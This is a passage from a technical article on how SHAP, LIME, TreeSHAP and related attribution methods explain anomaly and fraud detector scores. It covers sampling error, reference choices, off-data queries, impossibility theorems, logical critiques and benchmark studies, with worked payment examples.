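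In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) measured the error by explaining one prediction of a person's income 250 times. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs, and very little was bias. For a closely related estimator, they showed that the variance falls in proportion to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They also found that pairing each sampled set with its complement (the features it leaves out) reduces the error without extra computation. The original method gave no guidance on how many samples were enough, so they added a way to estimate the uncertainty and stop once it is small. A bank could instead fix the random seed so that every run gives the same numbers, but this would hide the error without reducing it.

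The best estimator depends on the dataset. In tests by Chen and colleagues, KernelSHAP with paired samples was the most efficient on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that drew more samples for the features with the most variable contributions did better.

The choice of background rows adds a separate error, which remains even if the software evaluates every set of features. Suppose a bank explains the example payment with 100 rows drawn at random from normal data. Each of the two attributions then has a standard error of 0.98. The exact value for usual spending is −1.00, so about 15% of such samples would give it a positive attribution. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 9,600 rows. Chen and colleagues suggest using clustering to help a small background set cover the data better.

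When LIME fits its linear model, it gives more weight to altered copies that resemble the original record, and it usually adds a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. Lundberg and Lee showed that KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with different weights and no penalty. They describe LIME's own settings as heuristic and point out that these settings do not generally produce Shapley values, so the attributions may not sum as Shapley values do. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the weighting strongly affected how the explanation divided non-linear effects among features.

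If LIME fits the example payment's four scores in the background-row column, halving a copy's weight for each value it replaces and applying no penalty, the coefficients are 18.63 for the amount and −2.42 for usual spending. They add up to 16.21, although the payment scored 19.05 above the reference score. The linear model also predicts 22.00 for the payment, which scored 21.05. A different weighting rule would give different coefficients.

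### Why an autoencoder expected something else

An autoencoder's anomaly score combines one reconstruction error per feature, so the simplest explanation is to list the largest errors. But a feature can have a large error because another feature is wrong. An autoencoder with a single linear unit in its middle layer, trained on the example's data, would reconstruct each feature as the average of the two. It would reconstruct the payment (2, 0) as (1, 1), with a squared error of 1 for each feature, compared with 0.05 for a typical normal payment. The two errors are equal and do not show how the features are related.

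Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, try to recover that relation in three steps:

1. Rank the features by reconstruction error and keep the worst ones, for example those that together make up 80% of the total.
2. For each of these features, use KernelSHAP to explain the value that the autoencoder reconstructed, in terms of the other features.
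3. Divide the attributions into those that pushed the reconstruction away from the true value, which contributed to the anomaly, and those that pushed it closer, which offset the anomaly.

They illustrate this with an invented prescription for a large quantity of painkillers. The true amount is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient is 30, has no other illness, and had a prescription five days earlier. These facts pushed the reconstruction down. A recent car accident pushed it up, toward the true amount, so it counts as offsetting the anomaly. An investigator who saw only the reconstruction errors would learn that the amount was odd, but not why the autoencoder reconstructed a smaller one.

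For the example payment, with the average record as reference, the method would show that the amount raised the reconstructed usual spending from 0 to 1, meaning that the payment looked like one from a bigger spender. This describes the mismatch better than a single number for each feature. However, the attributions add up to a reconstructed value minus its reference value, not to the anomaly score, so an auditor cannot add them across features to account for the alert.

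Antwarg and colleagues also tried adding a layer to the network that calculates the total error and running KernelSHAP on its output, which divides the score itself among the features. The features with the highest attributions were usually those with the largest reconstruction errors, so the researchers preferred the more detailed method. The choice of background rows also affected the more detailed method. In an artificial test with 5,000 anomalies, seven explanations left out a feature until the researchers used a larger background set.

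### Replacing features with the most normal values available

For anomaly scores, Takeishi and Kawahara avoid choosing a reference in advance. They define *v*(S) as the lowest score the record can reach if the features in S stay fixed and the others change within a neighbourhood of their original values. They do this because, if the features in S are not anomalous in themselves, some combination of the other values should make the whole record look normal.

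If we ignore the limit on the neighbourhood, the lowest score for the example payment is 0 when both features are free. With the amount fixed at 2, the lowest score is 4, at a usual spending of 1.8. With usual spending fixed at 0, the lowest score is 0, at an amount of 0. The amount therefore gets ½(4 − 0) + ½(21.05 − 0) = 12.53, and usual spending gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(21.05 − 4) = 8.53. Each is exactly 1 more than with conditional expectations. For this detector, the new definition gives the same pattern without requiring an estimate of how the features are distributed.

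A fixed reference can do worse than this because it may create new anomalies. Tritscher and colleagues replaced a bent section of wire in a photograph of a mesh with average pixel values. This removed the defect but left a blurred patch that did not look like normal mesh either. Replacements that depend on the features being kept are meant to avoid creating such anomalies.

Finding the lowest score for every set would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara simplify the search. They accept a local minimum near the original record, using a penalty to discourage large changes. They also run the search only *d* + 1 times, once with every feature free and once with each feature fixed on its own. For larger sets, they average the replacement values from these searches. They then estimate the attributions by regression, as in KernelSHAP.

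The averaging also applies when only one feature is fixed, which changes the result for the example payment. With the amount fixed, the replacement for usual spending becomes 0.9, halfway between 0 and 1.8, and the score is 8.26 instead of 4. The attributions become 14.66 for the amount and 6.39 for usual spending. These figures leave out the penalty because the published formula divides by the square of each original value, so it is undefined when usual spending is 0.

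The method needs a detector whose score changes smoothly enough to show which direction lowers it. Autoencoders and density models usually qualify, but an isolation forest does not because its score changes in steps. The search may also find a record that the detector wrongly scores as normal. Tritscher and colleagues saw this with images, where the replacement looked identical to the anomaly.

### TreeSHAP and the length of a path

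TreeSHAP avoids most of the sampling by using the structure of decision trees. Chen and colleagues describe two versions. The interventional version calculates the background-row attributions exactly, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of rows. The path-dependent version needs no background rows and approximates conditional expectations. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training records that went each way. Its results are the same every time, but they are biased because those proportions only roughly estimate the conditional distribution.

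*Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions* (Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the path-dependent version of SHAP works on an isolation forest. The value at the end of each path is the number of splits along the path, plus a correction for any records the tree did not separate. Low values indicate an anomaly, so a feature that made the record easier to isolate gets a negative attribution.

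Suppose one tree, built from 16 payments, splits first on the amount. Twelve payments go to the low side, where the path length is 5 after the correction. The four large payments then split on usual spending. Three go to the high side, with a path length of 4, and the example payment goes alone to the low side, with a path length of 2. If neither feature is present, the expected length is (12 × 5 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 2)/16, or 4.625. With only the amount it is 3.5, with only usual spending it is 4.25, and with both it is 2. The Shapley values are −1.69 for the amount and −0.94 for usual spending. Together they account for the 2.625 splits by which the path is shorter than expected. TreeSHAP repeats this for every tree and averages the results.

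These attributions divide the path length rather than the anomaly score. The detector converts the average path length into a score with an exponential formula, so dividing the score directly could give the features different shares. An alert that shows these attributions should therefore state their unit and explain the minus signs.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, 2026) proposes such a system for bank auditors, with an isolation forest of 100 trees, TreeSHAP and a dashboard. Lodhi tested it on 10,000 artificial transactions with four features. The average sizes of the SHAP values were 0.412 for the amount, 0.287 for transaction frequency, 0.198 for a change of location and 0.103 for the hour. These add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are rescaled shares rather than values measured in splits or in units of the score. Lodhi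 does not say which version of TreeSHAP produced them.

As in the lending example, a single number for each feature cannot show whether two features were suspicious separately or only together. Visser and colleagues built one dataset in which either of two features was enough to spot the outliers and another in which only the combination was unusual. SHAP gave the two features similar attributions in both. To distinguish such cases, the researchers also calculate the effect of adding both features in a pair minus the effects of adding each one separately. A positive result means that the features reveal more together, and a negative one means that they overlap.

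For the example payment, conditional expectations give 3 to the amount, −1 to usual spending and 17.05 to the pair, which matches how the payment is unusual. But the pair's value also depends on how the software fills in absent features. It is −8.53 with background rows and 0 with the average record as a fixed reference.

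## Why can a correctly computed attribution still mislead?

Sometimes an attribution misleads because the software estimated it badly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on models with on/off features, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. More sampling reduces these errors. Other faults would remain even with unlimited computing time, because they come from the quantity SHAP calculates or from what people infer from it.

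### Queries about records that cannot occur

Many security detectors score network flows. A flow summarizes one connection with values such as its protocol, duration and packet sizes, and these values constrain one another. For example, SYN flags, which open a connection, exist only in the TCP protocol, so a flow that uses the UDP protocol always has a SYN count of zero.

SHAP with background rows does not account for such rules. To measure what the SYN flags contributed to an alert on a TCP flow, it keeps the flags and replaces the protocol with one from another flow. If that other flow used UDP, the detector scores a UDP flow with SYN flags, which no network can produce.

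Suppose a detector gives a score of 10 to TCP flows with many SYN flags and 0 to every other flow that can occur. Let *s* be its score for a UDP flow with many SYN flags, which cannot occur. With an ordinary UDP flow as the reference, the Shapley values for the alert are 5 − *s*/2 for the protocol and 5 + *s*/2 for the flags. If *s* is 0, the two features share the credit equally. If *s* is 10, the flags get all of it, and if *s* is 30, the flags get 20 and the protocol gets −10. These three detectors score all real traffic identically, yet their explanations differ, even though each is correctly calculated. Training on real flows leaves *s* to chance, and a dishonest developer could also choose it on purpose.

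El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, call a record rule-valid if it satisfies a declared list of rules. They prove a valid-query invariance theorem: if two models give the same replies to every rule-valid query, an explanation method that sends only rule-valid queries must produce the same explanation for both.

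If two models agree on every rule-valid query, a method that sends only such queries gives both models the same explanation when run with the same record and random seed. The first query depends only on the record and the seed, so it is the same in both runs, and because it is rule-valid, the models' replies match. The second query depends only on the record, the seed and the first reply, so it matches too. The same reasoning applies to every later query, so both runs stop at the same point with the same replies and produce the same explanation. But if the reply to even one rule-breaking query can change the explanation, agreement on all valid queries no longer guarantees the same result.

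"Replies" here means everything the method reads from the model, which for some methods includes the slope of the score. Two models can have equal scores on every valid record but different slopes at those records. The theorem also applies to tests of explanations. A deletion test that replaces features with their averages could give a UDP flow a positive SYN count, and its result would then depend on model behaviour that no real flow triggers.

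To see whether the choice of queries matters in practice, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard and rule-respecting versions of several explanation methods on four intrusion datasets and three kinds of classifier (a neural network, a random forest and gradient boosting). The largest changes were in LIME. Standard LIME made its altered copies by adding random noise. The rule-respecting version drew a protocol, took the discrete values from training flows with that protocol, added noise to the continuous values, and repaired any broken rules.

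They ran each version repeatedly on the same flows and measured how much the lists of top features overlapped, with 1 meaning identical lists. Standard LIME scored a perfect 1 in six of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. The rule-respecting version averaged 0.575 on those six, ranging from 0.39 to 0.86. An auditor who took the perfect scores as a sign of reliability would have been relying partly on how standard LIME made its copies. In each of the other six combinations, the rule-respecting version was more repeatable than standard LIME, and the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.58.

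They also measured faithfulness as the correlation between the size of the attributions and how much the score fell when they replaced the top-ranked features with averages. This correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. It fell from 0.49 to −0.30 for the neural network on one dataset and rose from 0.18 to 0.66 for the random forest on another. These figures do not show which version of LIME is more faithful, because the test's own replacements can break the rules.

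The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the audit. The new LIME both changed the sampling and added the repairs, and nobody counted how many standard queries broke a rule, so the new sampling alone might account for much of the difference. SHAP's average coefficients moved less, from 0.63 to 0.62 for the neural network and from 0.58 to 0.71 for gradient boosting, but for tree models the researchers changed only the background rows and repaired nothing. The theorem shows that off-data queries can change an explanation, but how often they do so in real detectors is still unknown.

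Restricting the queries also has drawbacks. A repair may change several features at once, in which case the credit for one feature includes the effect of changing the others. Rules also exclude only impossible inputs, so they still allow a large payment from someone who hardly spends anything. Scoring such payments is the detector's job, so an auditor may well want to know how it responds to them.

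The problem is worst when features always move together. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some model behaviour on other records that the score alone left open. The paper studies a class of step-shaped models with two features that are equal in every real record. SHAP with background rows mixes values from different records, so most of its queries use artificial records in which the two features differ. Models that behave quite differently on real data can therefore be given the same SHAP values by adjusting only their scores on the artificial records, which makes the SHAP values completely uninformative here.

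### What an attribution cannot reveal about small changes

Customers and validators often want to know what would happen if one feature were a little different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer this. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** This is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
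- **Linearity.** If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the score along a straight line from the reference to the record.

The theorem also requires that the feature vary continuously around the record and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the record with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

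A user who sees only the attribution may want to tell apart two ways the score could respond to the feature near the record, such as rising and falling. For any two such behaviours and any rule the user applies, the rule's guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours, across all models in the class, add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two detectors both give a score of 0 at the reference amount of 0 and a score of 10 at an amount of 2. Completeness then requires an attribution of 10 for both. The first detector's score rises steadily by 5 per unit. The second detector's score rises by 10 per unit up to an amount of 1.5 and then falls at the same rate. Cutting the amount from 2 to 1.8 lowers the first score to 9 but raises the second to 12. The proof uses linearity to extend this to models with many features.

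So a positive attribution does not mean that a smaller value would have lowered the score, and an attribution of 0 does not mean that changing the feature would leave the score unchanged. For the payment in the running example, usual spending gets an attribution of 0 when the average record is the reference, yet raising usual spending by 1 would cut the score by 13.68.

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that such models may not be rare in practice. First, they prove that in a simple family of one-feature curves, with randomly drawn coefficients and a suitable reference, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to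 measure how the output responded, and checked whether the attributions predicted the response.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they query the model only near the record being explained. None of the methods did well on images. The tabular datasets included credit approvals but no anomaly detection, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about alerts.

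The theorem still allows some reliable conclusions about a model. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient is reliable for small enough changes. An auditor can also query the model directly, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. Assuming the output never changes faster than the features do, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would show whether changing ten features together by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test would find over 90% of real effects and raise no false alarms. With the same limits, their formula for a single feature requires only five queries.

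The detector's complexity therefore matters more than the choice of explanation method. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can put any record besides the explained one in its own tiny region and give it any score without affecting the SHAP values. They also prove that SHAP becomes informative when depth is limited, because a tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* different outputs and cannot fit every record separately.

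This reassures banks that use shallow trees only a little, because a detector that sums a hundred trees of depth 8 is equivalent to a single tree whose depth could reach 800. An explanation also counts as informative if it excludes any behaviour that has a positive chance of appearing in a sample, which is a very weak requirement.

### Credit for a feature that made no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to criticise SHAP. They fix some of a record's features and let the others take any value. If the output cannot change, the fixed features are sufficient for it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. All other features are irrelevant, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) stresses that they are never necessary for keeping or changing the output.

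The critics' main finding is that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, provide a very small example. With labels from fraud detection added, its scores are:

| Device | Card | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New | Foreign | 1 |
| New | Domestic | 1 |
| Known | Foreign | 1.5 |
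| Known | Domestic | −0.5 |

Consider a payment from a new device with a foreign card. Because the device is new, the score is 1 whatever the card, so the device is the only relevant feature. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 0.75. It becomes 1 if we know only that the device is new, and 1.25 if we know only that the card is foreign. The Shapley values are:

device = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

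card = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

An alert that printed the feature with the largest attribution would list the card, even though a domestic card would have produced the same score. The problem doesn't depend on the jumps in this table. Létoffé and colleagues give a continuous model, with a limit on how fast its output can change, in which the only relevant feature again gets an attribution of 0.

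*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that, in a single classifier, a feature that is crucial for the prediction can get a Shapley value of 0 while a useless one gets the largest value. The paper uses this to answer the objection that relevance and attribution are different measures, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. It adds that supporters promoted Shapley values on the grounds that features without influence would get 0.

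Both sides are partly right, because "influence" is ambiguous. The card does affect the score when the device is known, so SHAP can give the card some credit without violating its own conditions. The device's 0 is also a correct average of two opposite effects. But a reader who wants to know why this payment scored 1 would draw the wrong conclusion from both numbers. It would help to use a payment from a known device with a foreign card as the reference, which gives the device −0.5 and the card 0.

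It is harder to say how common such cases are. Huang and Marques-Silva found that these cases were not unusual among the on/off models they tested, but they treated every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is far from true of payments.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the choice of *v* rather than the Shapley formula. Létoffé and colleagues describe corrected scores that keep the formula but set *v*(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. The device then gets 1 and the card gets 0. In general, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

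For an anomaly detector, the output could be whether the record raises an alert. In the running example, an amount of 2 is not sufficient for an alert, because the score would be only 4 if usual spending were 1.8. Usual spending of 0 is not sufficient either, so both values are needed and each gets ½. A payment with an amount of 4 would score at least 16 whatever the customer's usual spending, so the amount gets 1 and usual spending gets 0. The corrected scores distinguish a payment that is odd in itself from one that is odd only in combination. Takeishi and Kawahara take a similar approach, looking for the lowest score that the record can reach with some features fixed. The corrected scores depend only on whether that minimum stays above the threshold, so they are the same for an amount of 40 as for an amount of 4.

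They can also take a lot of computation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that the new *v* is at least as hard to calculate as the old one. The nuSHAP tool avoids much of the work by checking sufficiency only on a sample of records, which weakens the guarantee. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets and concluded that they were essentially uncorrelated, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, average agreement was 0.84 on the easiest dataset, below 0.25 on several others, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. The two tools measure different things, so low agreement alone does not show which one an auditor should prefer.

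### True to the model or true to the data

When features are correlated, researchers disagree about whether an explanation should follow the model's formula or the patterns in the data. Suppose a detector uses the payment amount as its score and ignores the customer's usual spending. The correlation between the two is 0.9, as before, and both equal 2 for the payment in question. SHAP with background rows gives 2 to the amount and 0 to usual spending. With conditional expectations, usual spending of 2 implies an expected amount of 1.8. The amount then gets 1.1 and usual spending gets 0.9, almost half of the credit, even though the detector does not use it.

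In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is better in general. They use one experiment to illustrate that background rows are true to the model and another to illustrate that conditional expectations are true to the data.

For the first, they trained a simple linear model of loan default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the background-row ranking than with the other. The test was almost bound to favour that ranking, because in a linear model a feature's background-row attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature moves to the average. The result does still show that an applicant who wants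 a different decision should not waste effort on features that the model ignores.

The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional version found more of the 40 true genes because it gave some credit to genes the model had left out. But a different kind of linear model, which spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well with background rows. That model trained in seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

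Like the loan applicant, an auditor who asks what drove a detector's output needs the version that is true to the model. Conditional attributions may still be useful to a validator. If a bank has removed a customer's nationality from the inputs, they can show that other features still carry the same information, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary check of the correlations could reveal this too.

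*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that the correct attribution depends on why the features are correlated. If habitual spending causes larger payments, setting usual spending to 2 would raise the expected amount, and usual spending gets 0.9 in the example above. If both reflect the customer's income, changing usual spending would not change the amount, and usual spending gets 0. The distinction is sensible, but it requires causal knowledge that a bank may not have.

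Correlated features cause a further problem when a bank retrains its detector. Two equally accurate detectors may rely on different features from a correlated pair. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each detector, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases, and checks the proof with the software Lean. The paper also estimates that, in an idealised version of gradient boosting, one feature gets 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as much credit as the other, where *ρ* is their correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much. One alert from one fixed detector can still be explained faithfully, but the stated reason may change after retraining even if the alerts do not.

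### The case for the defence

SHAP's defenders can answer many of these criticisms by being strict about what the numbers mean. A Shapley value measures only average changes in the score relative to a stated reference. Chen and colleagues reject the view that having two versions is a fatal flaw, because each version is suited to a different question.

On this view, attributions mislead when people take them to mean something they don't measure. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as proof that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. But a value of zero can also come from two effects that cancel out, as with the new device in the fraud example.

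This defence works well against the impossibility theorem and the logical critique. Both show that the quantity SHAP computes does not support certain conclusions, but neither shows that SHAP computes it incorrectly. Günther and colleagues give a clear example of this difference. If a score is a sum of one function per feature, SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly. But if those functions can be arbitrarily complex, the attributions for one record give no information about how the model scores others.

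The defence is weaker when SHAP relies on off-data queries. SHAP may describe the detector's formula correctly, but an auditor has little use for an explanation that depends on how the formula treats impossible flows. The defence also assumes that readers know what the number measures, and an alert that reads "main reason: transaction amount" does not tell them. A customer will probably take it to mean that a smaller payment would have gone through. The bank can check that by running the smaller payment through the detector.

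## Do attributions find causes that researchers planted?

Researchers can test an explanation method by altering one feature of a normal record and explaining the new score. Because they know which feature they altered, they can mark the explanation right or wrong. In these tests, SHAP usually ranks the altered feature near the top if its new value is unusual by itself. It does much worse when the alteration only breaks a relation between features, as with a payment that is large for a customer with average spending.

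### Detectors with known wiring

Antwarg and colleagues built their detectors by hand, so they knew how each one worked. They generated a million records with six features. Four were random numbers, and the other two were the sums *X*5 = *X*1 + *X*2 and *X*6 = *X*3 + *X*4. They set the weights of several autoencoders to 1, −1 or 0 so that each network enforced one relation exactly. One network reconstructed *X*5 by adding *X*1 and *X*2, and another reconstructed *X*1 by subtracting *X*2 from *X*5.

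Researchers planted 5,000 anomalies by overwriting *X*5 or *X*6 with a random number. If *X*1 is 0.35 and *X*2 is 0.24, the adding network reconstructs *X*5 as 0.59 regardless of the false value in the record. A correct explanation of that reconstruction includes only *X*1 and *X*2. SHAP failed only in the seven cases that needed a larger background set, perhaps because a feature's attribution in an adding network is nearly zero when the feature's value is close to the background average.

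The subtracting network puts the large error on *X*1, although the false value is in *X*5. Antwarg and colleagues therefore pooled the explanations from three networks and counted the set *X*1, *X*2 and *X*5 as correct. An investigator would learn which relation had failed but not which of the three values was false. In a second test, with 22 on/off features, the autoencoder learned its own weights, and every explanation matched the expected set.

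Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, used digital circuits with 5 to 14 inputs. They replaced one logic gate with its opposite, such as NAND with AND, and counted every input combination that now gave a different output as an anomaly. The correct explanation is the set of inputs responsible for the wrong output. An algorithm finds this set by working backwards from that output. At each gate, it looks for the smallest sets of incoming signals that would change the gate's result if reversed, then follows those signals back to the circuit's inputs.

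In one faulty version of the smallest circuit, the output is 0 only if input 5 is on, input 2 is off, and inputs 3 and 4 are not both on. When all four inputs are off, the faulty circuit gives 1 and the intact one gives 0. The algorithm traces the faulty output to input 5 alone, because the output stays at 1 as long as input 5 is off. If all input combinations are equally common, the exact Shapley values are 0.35 for input 5, −0.11 for input 2, and −0.03 each for inputs 3 and 4. SHAP passes this test because input 5 has the largest value, although it also gives nonzero values to the other three inputs, which made no difference here.

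The researchers measured what share of an explanation's top k features were correct, where k is the number of correct features. KernelSHAP got 80% right on the smallest circuit and 63% on the largest, while LIME got 51% and 12%. Adding irrelevant inputs also hurt LIME far more than SHAP.

These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, since the researchers picked the background size that gave the best result for each circuit and measure. The detector was also a table that matched each row of the intact circuit to its faulty counterpart, so it had not learned anything that could be wrong. Some faults changed every row, so the anomalies were not always rare. A group at the University of Würzburg trained neural networks to compute logical functions of 12 features and found that explaining them was "no trivial task".

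### Altered records from real datasets

Takeishi and Kawahara planted anomalies in six public datasets, on subjects ranging from thyroid disease to network attacks. They took a normal record and moved one randomly chosen feature up or down by one to two standard deviations. They did this 100 times for each dataset and explanation method, using four anomaly scores: one from a density model, two from a type of autoencoder, and one from DAGMM, which combines the two.

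Takeishi and Kawahara used the mean reciprocal rank, in which an explanation scores 1 if it ranks the altered feature first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. They averaged the results over 24 combinations of dataset and anomaly score. KernelSHAP scored 0.39 when its background consisted of typical records from across the training data, and 0.60 when it consisted of the record's nearest normal neighbours. Their own method, which looks for replacement values that lower the anomaly score, scored 0.66. All three estimate Shapley values and differ mainly in what they use as a reference.

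For the autoencoder, however, ranking features by reconstruction error did as well as the new method, with both averaging about 0.72. Takeishi and Kawahara suggest this was because they chose the alterations independently of the rest of the record. An altered feature then tends to stand out by itself, so the test is a poor measure of how well a method handles relations between features. But looking at features one at a time did not always work. With the density model on a dataset of 166 features, ranking each feature by how rare its own value was scored 0.06, compared with 0.95 for the new method.

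They also tested real anomalies, whose causes were unknown. For each dataset, they used a statistical test to find the feature that differed most between normal and anomalous records, and treated it as the right answer for every anomaly. On the four datasets they tested this way, their method's average score fell from 0.71 for planted anomalies to 0.54. With the density model on breast cancer data, no method scored above 0.36. Some of the drop probably comes from using one answer for a whole dataset, because records in the same dataset can be anomalous for different reasons.

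### Frauds committed in a business game

Auditors can help supply more realistic examples of fraud with the evidence marked. In *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection*, Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues (2022) had five participants run a simulated manufacturing company on real SAP accounting software. One participant also committed fraud, following an auditing expert's instructions. The twelve schemes included overpaying a supplier in return for a kickback and having goods delivered to a private address. Experts then marked the entries in each record that pointed to the fraud.

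For their 2023 review, Tritscher and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 32,337 records of honest play and explained its scores for 86 fraudulent records. They measured how well the attributions ranked the marked features above the others, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With default settings, SHAP scored 74.4 and LIME 75.7. Changing SHAP's reference made much more difference:

| Reference for SHAP | Agreement with the auditors' marks |
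|---|---|
| Nearest normal record | 56.0 |
| Average of the training data | 74.4 |
| All zeros | 82.1 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's replacement values | 88.6 |

Nearest neighbours came last here, although they had clearly improved KernelSHAP in Takeishi and Kawahara's tests, so a bank could not have chosen the best reference from either study alone. Multiplying each feature's value by the slope of the score needs much less computation, and it scored 88.1. Random attributions scored 22.7, where one would expect about 50, so the gaps between methods are easier to interpret than the scores.

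Tritscher and colleagues ran the same comparison on photographs of damaged wire mesh. SHAP scored 64.5 with its default reference, and random attributions scored 50.2. Integrated Gradients reached 96.2 when its reference was an image adjusted until the detector scored it as normal. But the adjusted images still showed the damage, so the researchers consider it unclear what such explanations mean.

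### Explanations that come with the detector

In 2026, Diop tested whether a detector's own explanation can do better than SHAP. The detector, WAND, scores records along about a thousand random directions and along each feature separately. A direction is a weighted combination of features, such as the amount minus usual spending. WAND measures how much further a record sticks out along each direction than normal data would, and combines the results into a score.

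The native explanation multiplies a feature's weight in each direction by the distance between the feature's value and the median. It then adds up these products, counting a direction more if the record lies further out along it. Diop also tried another native version, which multiplies the distance from the median by the slope of the score.

Diop generated strongly correlated normal data with 50, 100 or 200 features and altered three or six features in each anomaly. In one set, he shifted each feature independently, so its value was unusual by itself. In the other, he moved the features together in the direction in which they normally vary least, so each value stayed close to normal but the combination was extreme.

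The table shows how well each method ranked the altered features above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. SHAP and LIME explained WAND's score. ECOD and the isolation forest each explained their own score with a built-in method. ECOD scores how extreme each feature is separately.

| Explanation | Features unusual by themselves | Broken correlation | Extra queries per record |
|---|---|---|---|
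| WAND, from directions | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0 |
| WAND, from slopes | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.887 | 0.632 | 9,745 |
| LIME | 0.585 | 0.504 | 600 |
| ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0 |
| Isolation forest | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0 |

SHAP did well when the altered values were unusual by themselves, but no method did well on broken correlations, and WAND's lead over SHAP there was small. The payment with an amount of 2 and usual spending of 0 shows one reason. Usual spending is at its median, so both of WAND's explanations multiply its share by zero and give all the credit to the amount. SHAP gives the same answer when the average record is its reference. A native explanation avoids sampling error, but it can still omit one of the two features in a broken correlation. It can also be computed from the detector in more than one way, and the feature rankings from WAND's two versions had an average correlation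 of 0.80 across real datasets.

The isolation forest's explanation was no better than chance. Diop counted which features the trees had used to isolate a record, giving more weight to splits near the top. But an isolation forest picks those features at random, so the count carries little information about the record. Diop acknowledges that better methods for isolation forests exist and that he did not test them. TreeSHAP, for example, scores a feature by how much it shortened the record's path through the trees, rather than by whether it appeared there.

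Diop also ran a deletion test on 33 real datasets. He replaced the highest-ranked features with their medians and measured how quickly the anomaly score fell, then restored them and measured how quickly it recovered. On a scale from −1 to 1, WAND's explanation from directions scored 0.63, SHAP 0.52, LIME 0.34, ECOD 0.29 and the isolation forest 0.03. The test may favour WAND because WAND's attributions already depend on each feature's distance from the median. Diop did not try other replacement values.

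Diop designed WAND, ran the comparison himself, and tried SHAP and LIME only on that detector. His results are good evidence that WAND users have little reason to add SHAP, especially since SHAP took about 230 milliseconds per record and WAND's native explanation took 0.04. They are weaker evidence about SHAP on a bank's gradient-boosted classifier, and LIME's poor results may not carry over to other detectors either. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin found both LIME and SHAP accurate on random forests trained to recognise simulated thruster and reaction wheel faults.

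### The same record from two different errors

Low scores on broken correlations do not necessarily mean that the explanations were unfaithful. Suppose a researcher starts with an average payment, where the amount and usual spending are both 0, and raises the amount to 2. Another starts with a big spender's typical payment, where both are 2, and lowers usual spending to 0. Both end up with the same record, which the detector scores 21.05, but the planted cause is the amount in the first case and usual spending in the second.

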